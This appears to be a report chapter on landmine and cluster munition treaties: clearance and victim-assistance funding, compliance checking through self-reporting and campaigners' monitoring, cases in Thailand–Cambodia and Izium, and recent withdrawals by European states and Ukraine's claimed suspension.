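Money is the other constraint, and it does not always go where people face the greatest danger. Donors and affected states spent about $116 million in 2025 to deal with cluster munition contamination in parties to the treaty. Germany spent $33.2 million of this on its own contamination, which lies on a military site closed to the public. Foreign donors gave $74 million to Iraq, Laos, Lebanon and South Sudan. Chad received none of the donor money, released no land that year and could not pay even for classes to warn people about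 unexploded submunitions.

The treaties offer little guidance on how much donors should give. Parties "in a position to do so" must help others with clearance, and each government judges for itself what it can afford. The United States, which has joined neither treaty, was long among the largest donors. When it froze foreign aid in February 2025 and then ended grants, programmes in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan lost clearance teams. Annual contributions to the UN's trust fund for mine action fell from $125 million to $46 million in the seven years to 2025, according to a UN report covered by YubaNet (2026). Total spending on mine action nevertheless rose by about 5 per cent in 2025, to $1.1 billion. International money increasingly goes to a few countries at war, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and other badly contaminated countries get much less.

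### Who counts as a victim, and who pays

The Mine Ban Treaty was the first disarmament treaty to include a duty towards people the weapon had injured. That duty is in one short clause of Article 6 and applies only to parties "in a position to do so". The clause is worded mainly as a promise by donors. It does not define a victim or specify which government must provide a survivor with, for example, an artificial leg. The parties later agreed that the main responsibility lies with the state where survivors live. At least 40 parties have significant numbers of survivors.

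The Convention on Cluster Munitions turned this understanding into law. Article 5 obliges each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims in areas under its jurisdiction or control, and to provide for their social and economic inclusion. The government must assess what victims need, adopt a plan with a budget and a timetable, appoint an office to coordinate the work, consult victims and their organisations, and try to raise money at home and abroad.

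The treaty defines victims broadly, as people who have been killed or have suffered physical or psychological injury, economic loss, social marginalisation or a substantial loss of their rights because someone used cluster munitions. Affected families and communities also count. If a submunition kills a man in his field, his widow is a victim, and so are neighbours who lose income because they no longer dare to farm. They qualify as victims without having to show which air force dropped the bomb.

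A party also may not favour these victims over people with similar injuries from other causes, and treatment may differ only according to need. A clinic therefore cannot turn away a woman who lost her leg in a road accident because its budget is for bomb victims. This is fair to patients and suits an ordinary health service, but it makes results hard to measure. Unlike the number of submunitions destroyed, better care for survivors often does not show up separately in disability statistics.

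Putting the duty to help victims on the state where they live can burden a country that did not cause the harm. Laos is the country worst affected by cluster munitions because of bombs dropped more than 50 years ago by the United States, which is not a party. Even between parties, the treaty only "strongly" encourages a past user to help with clearance. Defenders of this arrangement can point out that survivors need surgery at once, in a hospital their own government runs, and that a rule requiring the attacker to pay would give them nothing if the attacker stayed outside the treaty. Under Article 6, other parties are to share the cost if they are in a position to do so.

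In 2024 donors earmarked $36.4 million for mine victims, 23 per cent less than in 2023 and only 5 per cent of international funding for mine action. Clearance received 75 per cent. The share for victims was again 5 per cent in 2025. Two-thirds of the 2024 money for victims went to Afghanistan, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. If all of it had gone to the 4,325 people whom Landmine Monitor recorded as injured that year, each would have received about $8,400, with nothing left for survivors of earlier years, many of whom need care for life. These figures exclude what governments spend through their own hospitals, which nobody has added up.

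More governments have written plans for assisting survivors, but the plans have helped less than they should have. Between reviews, the number of parties to the cluster munition treaty with a comprehensive national strategy rose from four to nine. Yet the Handicap International summary describes a widening gap between policies on paper and the services people can reach, and attributes it mostly to a lack of lasting funds. Survivors still face high costs and shortages of staff and materials. In Laos, cuts in US aid forced the main project supporting victims to close, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Elsewhere there has been some practical progress. Tajikistan opened community centres in several districts where mine survivors can get assistive devices, and survivors or their representatives helped coordinate assistance in 15 parties to the mine treaty.

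In September 2026 the parties to the cluster munition treaty agreed a new action plan for 2027–32 (CEOBS, *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment*, 2026). A draft by the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) asked each party to build lasting national capacity for clearance and victim assistance. Survivors would then be less vulnerable if a donor changed its policy, but building that capacity would be hard for Chad or South Sudan.

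### Clearance and assistance for autonomous weapons

Proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly covered which systems to ban and how to limit the rest, as the ICRC's two-tier approach does. Clearance has attracted less interest, which is fairly reasonable because an uncrewed aircraft that fires a missile and flies home leaves no more to clear than a crewed one does, even if it selects its own target.

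Some autonomous weapons would still leave explosives behind. An attack drone that carries its own warhead and crashes short of its target may lie in a field with a live charge, like a dud shell. The CCW's Protocol V, adopted in 2003, already covers such remnants, including those from autonomous munitions. It obliges parties to clear unexploded ordnance from territory they control once the fighting is over, to help, where feasible, to clear ordnance they used elsewhere, and to record, as far as practicable, where they fired ordnance. A new treaty could usefully add a duty to tell clearance teams whether a crashed drone's sensors might still be active and how to switch the drone off.

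A drone designed to land beside a path and explode when someone walks past seems to fit the definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the Mine Ban Treaty would probably already prohibit it and require its clearance. The treaty also covers anti-personnel mines that drones drop, a practice that MAG describes as a growing humanitarian concern. The contamination then comes from the mines, so the clearance work is the same whether software or a pilot chose where to drop them.

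Victim assistance is harder to transfer to a ban on autonomous weapons. Cluster munition victims don't have to identify the attacker, but someone has to know that a cluster munition injured them, which fragments or duds usually show. An autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a remotely operated one with the same warhead. If a fund paid only victims of autonomous weapons, it might treat two people with the same injuries differently because of software that neither could see.

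A treaty on autonomous weapons could build on the non-discrimination rule in the cluster munition treaty. It could oblige parties to assist people injured in armed conflict according to need, so survivors would not have to prove how a weapon chose its target. However, governments might well refuse this duty because it would extend far beyond the weapon the treaty bans. It would also leave most of the cost with the country under attack, which might never have owned an autonomous weapon.

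Other proposals would make the state that uses a weapon pay for the harm it causes. A state that violates humanitarian law is already liable for compensation under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but victims have few ways to claim it. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations committed by their autonomous weapons even if no individual intended them. Criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, and both may be absent when software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Under her proposal, victims could be compensated even if no programmer or commander was guilty of a crime.

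In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic accepted that a no-fault scheme could help victims financially but objected that it would hold nobody to account. The objection is sound, though a survivor with hospital bills may reasonably care more about the money. Compensation from the weapon's user is also difficult to obtain in practice. Assistance can begin with a medical examination, but a claimant for compensation has to establish whose weapon it was and, if the rule covers only autonomous weapons, that no human chose the target. The attacking state usually holds most of the evidence on both points.

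## Checking compliance without inspectors

Unlike some other arms treaties, neither treaty has permanent inspectors, and no international official can turn up at a party's depot to count the weapons inside. Governments report on themselves, punish their own citizens for violations and can question each other, while a network of campaigners collects evidence from outside. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though those bans have no compliance measures at all.

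### Annual reports and national law

Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives a new party 180 days to send its first report to the UN Secretary-General. It must then send an update by 30 April each year. The reports cover the stocks and types of mine, mined areas, mines kept for training, the conversion or closure of mine factories, and warnings to civilians. The Secretary-General forwards them to the other parties, but the treaty does not require anyone to check them.

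In 2025 only 79 of the 163 parties that owed an update under the Mine Ban Treaty (officially the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention) had sent one, or 48 per cent, according to the treaty's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). Many of those that had not filed have little to report, since 49 parties have no duty left except the report itself. Barbados, which is unlikely to hold mines, last filed in 2003. But 22 of the 58 parties listed as keeping mines for training had not filed either. One was Belarus, which keeps about 4,500 mines. Djibouti's latest figure, 2,996 mines, dates from 2004.

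Even without inspections, a country's annual reports can reveal discrepancies, because each year's figures should be consistent with the previous year's. Sri Lanka reported 7,339 mines in 2023 and used up 2,304 in 2024, so 5,035 should have remained, but it reported 6,121. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) noted the discrepancy and suggested that Sri Lanka might have acquired more mines without reporting them. A clerical error could also explain the surplus of 1,086, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

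Article 9 of the landmine treaty requires each party to use its own law, including criminal penalties, to prevent and suppress banned acts by people under its jurisdiction or control. Forty-two parties have reported neither a new law nor a judgement that their existing laws are enough. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) records that in March 2025 a committee of states wrote to every party with outstanding obligations under this article. Such laws can deter an arms dealer, or a soldier who lays mines without orders, but they are a weak check on a government that has decided to use mines, because it usually controls the prosecutors.

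### Requests for clarification and fact-finding missions

Article 8 of the Mine Ban Treaty sets out what a party can do when it suspects another party of a breach.

1. The accusing government sends a request for clarification, with its evidence, through the Secretary-General. The accused government has 28 days to answer.
2. If the answer is late or unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties. It can also propose a special meeting, which goes ahead if at least a third of the parties (at present 54) agree within 14 days. Either government can meanwhile ask the Secretary-General for his "good offices", meaning help as a go-between.
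3. The meeting decides whether to pursue the matter. If it needs more facts, it can authorise a mission of up to nine experts by majority vote. The accused government can also invite a mission at any time without a vote.
4. The Secretary-General picks the experts from a list of people whom the parties have nominated. Citizens of the accusing state cannot serve.
5. The experts give at least 72 hours' notice. They may stay in the country for 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site, unless the parties involved agree on longer.
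6. The experts report to the parties, who can ask the accused state to correct the breach by a certain date.

On paper a mission has considerable powers. The host must let the experts into relevant areas and installations under its control, and do what it can to let them speak to the people they need. It may shield sensitive equipment, but must then make a reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. But the procedure is slow. An unwilling government could have about two months to prepare, since it gets 28 days to answer, the parties get 14 to respond, convening the special meeting takes another 14, and three days' notice is required before the mission arrives. That is long enough to empty a depot, though removing a large minefield without leaving traces would be much harder.

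The Convention on Cluster Munitions also lets a party request clarification from another, with a 28-day limit for the reply, but it does not provide for a fact-finding mission, so its parties would first have to agree on how to investigate.

Apparently, no fact-finding mission has ever taken place. Thailand (2025) told the parties on 4 December 2025 that Article 8 had never been used before its dispute with Cambodia. A year later, Cambodia was still offering to cooperate with a mission, so that dispute had apparently not led to one either.

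Most parties have preferred quieter methods. In 2014 they set up the Committee on Cooperative Compliance, in which four parties talk to governments suspected of a breach and report to the rest. Much of its work is correspondence, such as a March 2025 letter reminding all 164 parties why reporting matters, described in the committee's observations for that year (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025). The committee cannot compel anyone to reply, and its members are themselves parties whose conduct may come into question.

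### The campaigners' Monitor

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, created Landmine Monitor in June 1998, before the treaty entered into force. Since 2010 it has been called the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor and has covered both treaties. More than a dozen researchers follow over 30 countries, with help from local campaigners. They compare government reports with other public information, such as clearance records, news reports and soldiers' posts on social media. They publish country profiles and an annual survey of each treaty.

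Gubrud and Altmann call the Monitor the landmine treaty's de facto verification mechanism, although the International Campaign to Ban Landmines does not present it as a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime. The Monitor's staff make some field visits, but it does not send them into war zones, and it has no right to enter a depot. Mine Action Review, another outside project, tracks parties to the cluster munition treaty against 20 indicators, some of them on transparency and compliance. It also works largely from official reports and statements.

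Campaigners who monitor compliance may be biased, since they want the ban to succeed and depend on donors. Nine governments and the Holy See helped to pay for the Monitor in 2025. Still, the Monitor has published findings awkward for both the campaign and its funders. It reported that the United States, one of the nine, had announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. It has also collected evidence that Ukraine, a party to the mine treaty with many sympathisers, has laid such mines. The Monitor asks governments for corrections. A biased choice of cases would be harder to notice than a false claim, but with so few other observers, the larger problem is probably places that nobody monitors.

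### Thailand and Cambodia, 2025

On 16 July 2025 three Thai soldiers on a routine patrol near the Cambodian border set off a mine. A week later another blast blew off a soldier's leg and injured four others, and the two countries then fought for four days. Both are parties to the Mine Ban Treaty. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying the mines, and Cambodia denied it.

The Thai army found most of the evidence. It identified the mines as PMN-2s, round plastic blast mines of Soviet design, which Thailand says it has never used or stocked. After the ceasefire, Thai troops recovered 18 anti-personnel mines, two in the ground and 16 in a sack, from a position that Cambodian forces had occupied during the fighting. In September they found four more PMN-2s on a patrol route.

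Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its side of the border, and that erosion, floods and shifting vegetation could make them look newer than they were. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia examined images taken by the Thai military and Reuters. The expert judged that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most, and did not find it credible that floodwater could clean a mine and then neatly rebury it. This is fairly strong evidence of when the mines were laid but weaker evidence of who laid them, because nothing on a PMN-2 mine shows who last owned it.

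Thailand then became the first party to use the formal procedure. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had the ambassador in New York send a request for clarification on 24 July, the day after the second blast. The Secretary-General replied on 31 July, offering to pass the request on and inviting more material, which the Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations (2025) supplied on 22 August. Cambodia answered in October. Throughout this period, Cambodia held one of the four seats on the Committee on Cooperative Compliance, alongside Belgium, Germany and Peru.

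The answer did not satisfy Thailand, whose foreign minister complained that Cambodia had not addressed the specific incidents, according to The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*. At the parties' meeting in December 2025, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for the Secretary-General's good offices to help set up an independent fact-finding mission. By then another mine had exploded, two weeks after the two countries signed a joint declaration in Kuala Lumpur.

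On 3 December 2026, Cambodia again denied using mines, according to CEN (2026), a Cambodian news site. It accused Thailand of acting as accuser, investigator and judge, and of choosing which places and objects outside observers could examine. Cambodia pointed out that the Monitor had not identified who laid the mines. It offered to take part in a joint investigation with regional observers or to cooperate with an Article 8 mission.

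The complaint about custody of the evidence is serious, whoever laid the mines, because after more than a year under Thai control the sites and the recovered mines are weaker evidence than they were in July 2025. Article 8 also fits this case poorly. It sends experts to places the accused state controls, such as a suspected secret depot, but here the accuser controlled the sites. Thailand remarked that the drafters did not have in mind one party laying mines on another's territory. Even so, Thailand could have admitted independent experts to the sites, and Cambodia could have invited a mission to its side of the border without waiting for a vote.

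### Izium, 2022

Russian forces held the Ukrainian city of Izium from April to September 2022. Human Rights Watch researchers arrived nine days after Russian control ended and interviewed more than 100 people, including victims, doctors and deminers. In January 2023 they reported that rockets had scattered PFM mines, the small winged type still in Ukraine's stockpile, near Russian military positions in and around the city. The mines had killed or injured at least 11 civilians. Their location suggested that Ukrainian forces had fired them, and Ukraine, unlike Russia, is a party to the treaty. A UN commission of inquiry found in March 2023 that Ukrainian forces were probably responsible.

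Investigators in Izium could not identify the user from the type of mine, because both armies stock PFMs, so they needed more specific evidence. The type is more useful with some other mines. Ukraine never stocked the PMN-4 or the POM-3, and it destroyed its PMN-2s in 2003, so finding any of these in a Ukrainian field suggests that Russia used it.

Evidence of who had fired the mines came from the rockets that carried them. In May 2023 someone clearing explosives in the region posted photographs of two warhead sections from a type of rocket that carries only PFM mines, 312 at a time. Factory markings showed that a Soviet plant had made the rockets in 1986. Handwriting on one section included the Ukrainian word for "from" and a reference to an organisation in Kyiv. The markings and handwriting matched those in a photograph posted in August 2022 by the person thought to run an organisation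 in Kyiv that had donated to Ukraine's war effort. The factory markings alone would be consistent with use by either side, but a Russian crew is unlikely to have fired a rocket with that inscription.

The Committee on Cooperative Compliance took up the case with Ukraine. Ukraine promised to look into the reports, and in June 2024 it announced that its security service had opened a criminal investigation into mine use by "unidentified military personnel". The committee thanked Ukraine for its engagement and hoped to resolve the matter before the review conference that November. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that Ukraine gave no update at later meetings. No party requested clarification under Article 8. Many parties were supporting Ukraine against an invasion, which may have made them reluctant to press it.

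In November 2013 the Yemeni prime minister's office admitted that Yemen had violated the mine ban treaty during the 2011 uprising, when Republican Guard units laid anti-personnel mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. Journalists and campaigners had published evidence of the mines earlier in 2013. The president whom the Guard had served had left office by then, and a government finds it easier to admit what its predecessor's troops did. The other parties to the treaty discussed the matter with Yemen and never used the formal steps of Article 8.

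### Why light checking worked as far as it did

Outsiders could investigate each case because the mines were still there. A mine stays where a soldier put it until someone removes it or sets it off, so a researcher who arrives months later can still photograph it. Its shape identifies the type, and factory markings may show the plant and year. If a party has declared under Article 7 that it destroyed its mines of that type, the find suggests that either the declaration was false or someone else laid the mine.

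Laying mines also creates witnesses. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025. Surgeons treat many of the survivors, and clearance teams visit the accident sites. Neither group works for an inspectorate, but together they cover far more ground than a mission of nine experts could in 14 days. Cluster munitions leave similar evidence, such as duds, empty casings and tail sections.

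Hidden stockpiles are much harder to detect. The previously unknown cluster munitions in Britain and Afghanistan became known because the governments reported them, which a government trying to hide its stocks would not have done. Nobody knows how many undeclared mines parties still hold. The high rate of declared destruction is good evidence only of what governments did with the stocks they declared.

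Most governments could accept that uncertainty because a secret stock of mines offers a limited advantage. Mines don't stop anyone until soldiers lay them, and laid mines can reveal the breach. An army needs a great many to hold a long front, so a few thousand hidden in a depot would rarely decide a war. Gubrud and Altmann list a weapon's military significance among the factors that determine how strict a treaty's verification needs to be. It probably also helped that many of the states that joined already had little use for mines. Letters from a committee have had little visible effect on governments that believe they need mines to survive, such as Ukraine's.

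Checking compliance without inspectors depends largely on the weapon being a physical object. A mine lasts, and an expert who finds one can recognise it as a banned type. A crashed drone's serial numbers and airframe may reveal who built it, but not whether a human chose the target. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, doctors and clearance teams would still find victims and debris, and campaigners could still publish photographs, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had broken the rule.

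Whether cheating brings only a limited advantage depends less on the weapon's physical form than on its military value and how quickly a state can bring it into use. A government that has given up its mines must make or buy new ones, move them to the front and lay them. Gubrud and Altmann warn that a remotely operated weapon with the right sensors might need only new software, or a change to a software setting, to attack on its own. They think some autonomous weapons could be very valuable in war, and see a significant risk that states would secretly prepare an autonomous mode for weapons they had declared to be under human control.

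## When states stay out, break the ban or leave

For about fifteen years after the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force in 1999, governments laid, made and sold fewer anti-personnel mines, and mines killed and injured fewer people. Casualties later rose, and since March 2025 five European states have left one or both treaties. Ukraine, which cannot leave while it is at war, says it has suspended the mine treaty.

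### The years of progress

By the Monitor's count, mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and about nine a day by 2013. Of the more than 50 states that have made anti-personnel mines, around 40 have stopped. Trade shrank even further, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines new casualties show need support treaty ban* (2024) describes a "virtual end to transfers". In the few years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Monitor could confirm new use by hardly any government except Myanmar's, although armed groups went on laying home-made mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. MAG counts at least 65 for 2026 but includes suspected contamination, so the two counts may not be comparable.

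Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have a better record of compliance. Human Rights Watch (2026) knows of no confirmed use by a party since governments adopted the treaty in 2008. Ten countries, none of them parties, used cluster munitions in the treaty's first 15 years, according to UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025). Eighteen countries have stopped making the weapons, and all of them except Argentina have joined the treaty.

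### How much of this the treaties caused

Part of the change began before the treaty. The United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and other exporters followed, so the trade was already shrinking when negotiators met in Oslo in 1997. American forces last used such mines on any scale in the Gulf War of 1991. Casualties depend heavily on where wars are being fought. They fell partly because long conflicts ended in heavily mined countries such as Angola, for reasons other than the treaty, and partly because clearance teams removed old mines, which the treaty helped to fund and organise.

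Governments chose whether to join the treaties, so comparing parties with outsiders does not settle whether the treaties changed behaviour. Critics of the bans argue that they bound mainly states that did not need the weapons. Russia, the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have stayed out of both treaties, a group that includes most of the countries that expect to fight a large land war or have already fought one. Many parties had few or no mines to give up. A government that never meant to lay mines will comply with a ban on them, so its compliance does not show that the treaty had an effect.

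The objection holds for many parties, but some gave up weapons that their armies valued. British troops fired M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003, and in 2008 Britain agreed to give up all its cluster munitions. Finland is a stronger counterexample, because it has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and kept about a million anti-personnel mines to help defend it. After years of argument at home, it joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed the mines.

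The recent exits are also evidence that the treaty had constrained the states that left. Poland now plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland has announced plans to make one million from 2028, according to Norwegian People's Aid figures reported by Teknisk Ukeblad. Both governments gave formal notice, waited six months and put up with public criticism before leaving. They could have rebuilt a stock in secret, since no inspector could have searched their depots, but there is no sign that they did. For more than a decade, the treaty seems to have kept both countries from holding a weapon they now want in large numbers. The exits are weaker evidence that the treaty restrains use, since neither country was at war in that time.

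It is harder to show that the treaties restrained states outside them. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped production. Production has since resumed under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense, according to Mines Action Canada. The United States avoided exporting cluster munitions for years, then announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). If stigma had been restraining these governments, it no longer did once they saw an urgent military need.

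Thailand has joined the mine treaty but not the cluster munition treaty. In its 2025 border conflict, it fired cluster munitions into Cambodia while accusing Cambodia of laying mines. This is consistent with the view that treaty membership affects what an army does, but Thai forces may also have had more use for a weapon that reaches distant targets than for one that sits in the ground. One conflict is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

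### How a state leaves

Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty gives every party the right to withdraw. A withdrawing state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is engaged in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same rule.

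In September 2024, Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing the threat from Russia. It became the first state to withdraw from that treaty. Human Rights Watch reports that at least 47 countries condemned the decision. Lithuania did not reverse it, and within months was preparing to leave the mine treaty too.

| State | Treaty it left | Notice | Exit took effect |
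|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to leave the mine treaty, in mid-April 2025, according to Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. All five governments gave much the same reason, which ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes as the "security situation in our region". Finland added, in a statement carried by Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025), that it was still committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims and had based its decision on its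 defence needs. According to the Arms Control Association, no state had left the mine treaty before, and no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many parties.

The clause on armed conflict is meant to stop a government from dropping the ban when it is most tempted to use mines. If Russia had attacked Finland in December 2025, Finland would have had to fight without anti-personnel mines for as long as the war lasted. But the clause also gives a government that thinks war is possible within ten years a reason to leave early, because once war starts it will be too late to withdraw. The five states left while they were at peace, as the treaty allows.

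All five are still parties to the CCW's amended protocol of 1996, so they are still bound by some rules. But the protocol's rules on fences and patrols offer the least protection when an army has to retreat, which is when the Baltic states would be most likely to lay mines.

Outside Europe, the treaties have continued to gain members. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the mine treaty in 2025, and Lebanon followed in 2026 despite being in an armed conflict. The mine treaty now has 162 parties, and 35 states are outside it, four more than the 31 that Landmine Monitor counted in 2025. Vanuatu joined the cluster munition treaty in September 2025, bringing that treaty back to 112 parties. Human Rights Watch's figure of 124 "members" includes the 12 signatories.

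### Ukraine's claim to have suspended the treaty

In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the operation of the landmine treaty rather than withdrawing, because a withdrawal would not have taken effect until its war with Russia ended. According to Global Rift, Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, and that their mass use since 2022 has given the attacker "an asymmetric advantage".

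Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reject the suspension, and Landmine Monitor calls it unlawful. The Mine Ban Treaty provides for withdrawal but not for suspension. Under the general law of treaties, a state may suspend a treaty if the treaty allows it or all the other parties agree, and neither is true here. A state may also suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change and it radically alters their remaining obligations.

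Russia's invasion is large enough to count as a fundamental change for Ukraine, which ratified the treaty in peacetime in 2005. But the drafters foresaw war. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, and Article 20 covers a party that wants to leave during an armed conflict. Suspension would give Ukraine the wartime release that Article 20 denies it. Ukraine also cannot argue that Russia broke the treaty first, because Russia never joined.

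Ukraine's moral case is stronger than its legal case. Russia started the war, lays mines on a vast scale and has not accepted a similar limit. But if the other parties accepted Ukraine's suspension, any of them could suspend the ban as soon as it went to war. The ban would then apply fully only in peacetime, when armies have the least reason to lay mines. It would still stop parties from producing and stockpiling mines between wars, but it would no longer protect civilians from mines laid by a party at war.

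The dispute has changed little on the battlefield. The reports from Izium concerned mines laid in 2022, three years before the suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines new use despite global ban* (2023) already listed Ukraine among the states that had used anti-personnel mines in the previous year. In November 2024 the United States decided to supply Ukraine with more, and a party that accepts such a delivery breaches the ban on acquiring these mines. Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* (2025) reported increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines, though the scale was unclear. A year later the Monitor found that Ukraine had been using them.

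The other parties can do little about it. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and Ukraine's supporters are reluctant to punish it for how it resists an invasion. Keeping Ukraine in the treaty has some value, since it remains bound to clear its land, report on its stocks and help survivors. It will need to do this after the war, whatever happens to the ban on use.

### Who uses the weapons now

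Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Of these, 1,955 died and 4,930 survived with injuries, according to Teknisk Ukeblad; the outcome for the rest is unknown. The total was 10 per cent higher than in 2024 and averaged 19 people a day, about twice the 2013 rate. Half of the civilian casualties whose age the Monitor recorded were children.

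The withdrawals did not cause this increase. None took effect before the last week of 2025, and there is no evidence that the departing states laid mines that year. Syria accounted for about 590 of the 650 additional casualties worldwide. Its total rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar still had more casualties than any other country, at 1,891, but this was down from 2,029 in 2024. The global total also includes casualties from vehicle mines, dud shells and other remnants that the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover, so it is a better measure of how dangerous old and current battlefields are than of whether parties obey the ban.

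Current use is better evidence of how well the two bans are working. The table lists the governments that the Monitor's 2026 surveys identified as users of either weapon. Its sources are ABC News for mines and Mines Action Canada for cluster munitions.

| State | New use of anti-personnel mines | Party to the Mine Ban Treaty | New use of cluster munitions | Party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions |
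|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Myanmar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| North Korea | Yes | No | Not confirmed | No |
| Russia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Thailand | Not confirmed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ukraine is the only government in the table that used a weapon it had promised to give up. Other parties may have done the same. The Monitor could not establish who laid the new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, or who used cluster munitions in May 2026 in Mali, a party to the 2008 treaty. Armed groups also laid anti-personnel mines in 12 countries, including Colombia and Togo. These groups cannot join the mine treaty, and the threat of prosecution under national law does little to deter a group already fighting the state.

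Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024, according to MAG. Of these casualties, 927 were in Ukraine, where attacks caused 902 and unexploded remnants caused 25. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so neither violated it. Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly against Israel in 2026. Campaigners have also alleged use by Israel, Pakistan, the Houthi forces in Yemen and possibly the United States, but the Monitor has not confirmed these allegations.

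Production is growing as well. The number of countries that make cluster munitions, or have not given up the option, rose from 17 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists Ukraine as the addition. Some of the 18 may not be making any now, but the Monitor found evidence of new production in nine, including China, Russia, India, South Korea and Poland. North Korea tested ballistic missiles with cluster warheads twice in April 2026, and Russia has used North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine. In September 2025 an Israeli supplier won a contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, which also seems to be planning to resume its own production.

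### The military case and the humanitarian reply

The states that left the mine treaty have long or exposed borders and far fewer soldiers than Russia. A minefield lets a small force slow a larger one. Infantry who reach it have to stop, go round or clear a path, and artillery and drones can hit them while they do. Anti-personnel mines also protect vehicle mines, which enemy engineers could otherwise walk up to and remove by hand. When Ukraine attacked in the south in the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields were among the main reasons its advance was slow. Officials in the five states conclude that it would be too dangerous to give up a weapon that their likely enemy uses freely.

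According to Teknisk Ukeblad, Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, replied that anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern war and hit almost only civilians. A 1996 ICRC study supports his first point. It examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had decided the outcome. Campaigners also note that states leaving the treaty would probably lay the mines on their own soil, where their citizens would live with them afterwards. The treaty allows its members to use anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand, which can serve some of the same purposes.

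Neither side has shown as much as it claims. The 2023 offensive shows that minefields can still slow a modern army, but those fields also contained anti-vehicle mines, and Russian drones, helicopters and artillery covered them, so it is unclear how much the anti-personnel mines added. The ICRC's study is 30 years old, and the ICRC was campaigning for a ban. A weapon can also be worth having without deciding a war. The high share of civilians among the casualties is evidence of the harm mines do over the years, but their military value depends on what they do to an attacker in the first days or weeks.

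If Poland bought 15 million mines, a number now under discussion, and laid them all along its borders with Russia and Belarus, there would be more than 20 for every metre. Clearance teams around the world destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. At that pace, removing 15 million would take about 130 years. Poland would probably keep most of them in storage, and teams can clear a mapped minefield much faster than an unrecorded one. But an army under attack may not have time to make good maps, and shelling and floods can move mines from their mapped positions.

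The disagreement is therefore partly about how to weigh the risk of invasion against the risk to civilians. A government can accept decades of mine clearance to avoid occupation if it thinks that a Russian invasion is likely and that mines would noticeably improve its chances. Someone who doubts either point will see a small military gain and a lasting danger to civilians. Global Issues reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the states that had left to rejoin quickly. They are unlikely to do so unless their view of Russia changes.

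### When a government changes its mind about a weapon

Poland and Finland joined the mine treaty in 2012, when most European governments thought a major land war on the continent very unlikely. Mines have changed little since then, but these governments now value having them much more. Neither treaty could prevent that, since each party decides for itself what it needs for its defence. An inspectorate would not have stopped the five states from leaving either, because they left openly and lawfully. Inspectors could only have confirmed that they complied until they left.

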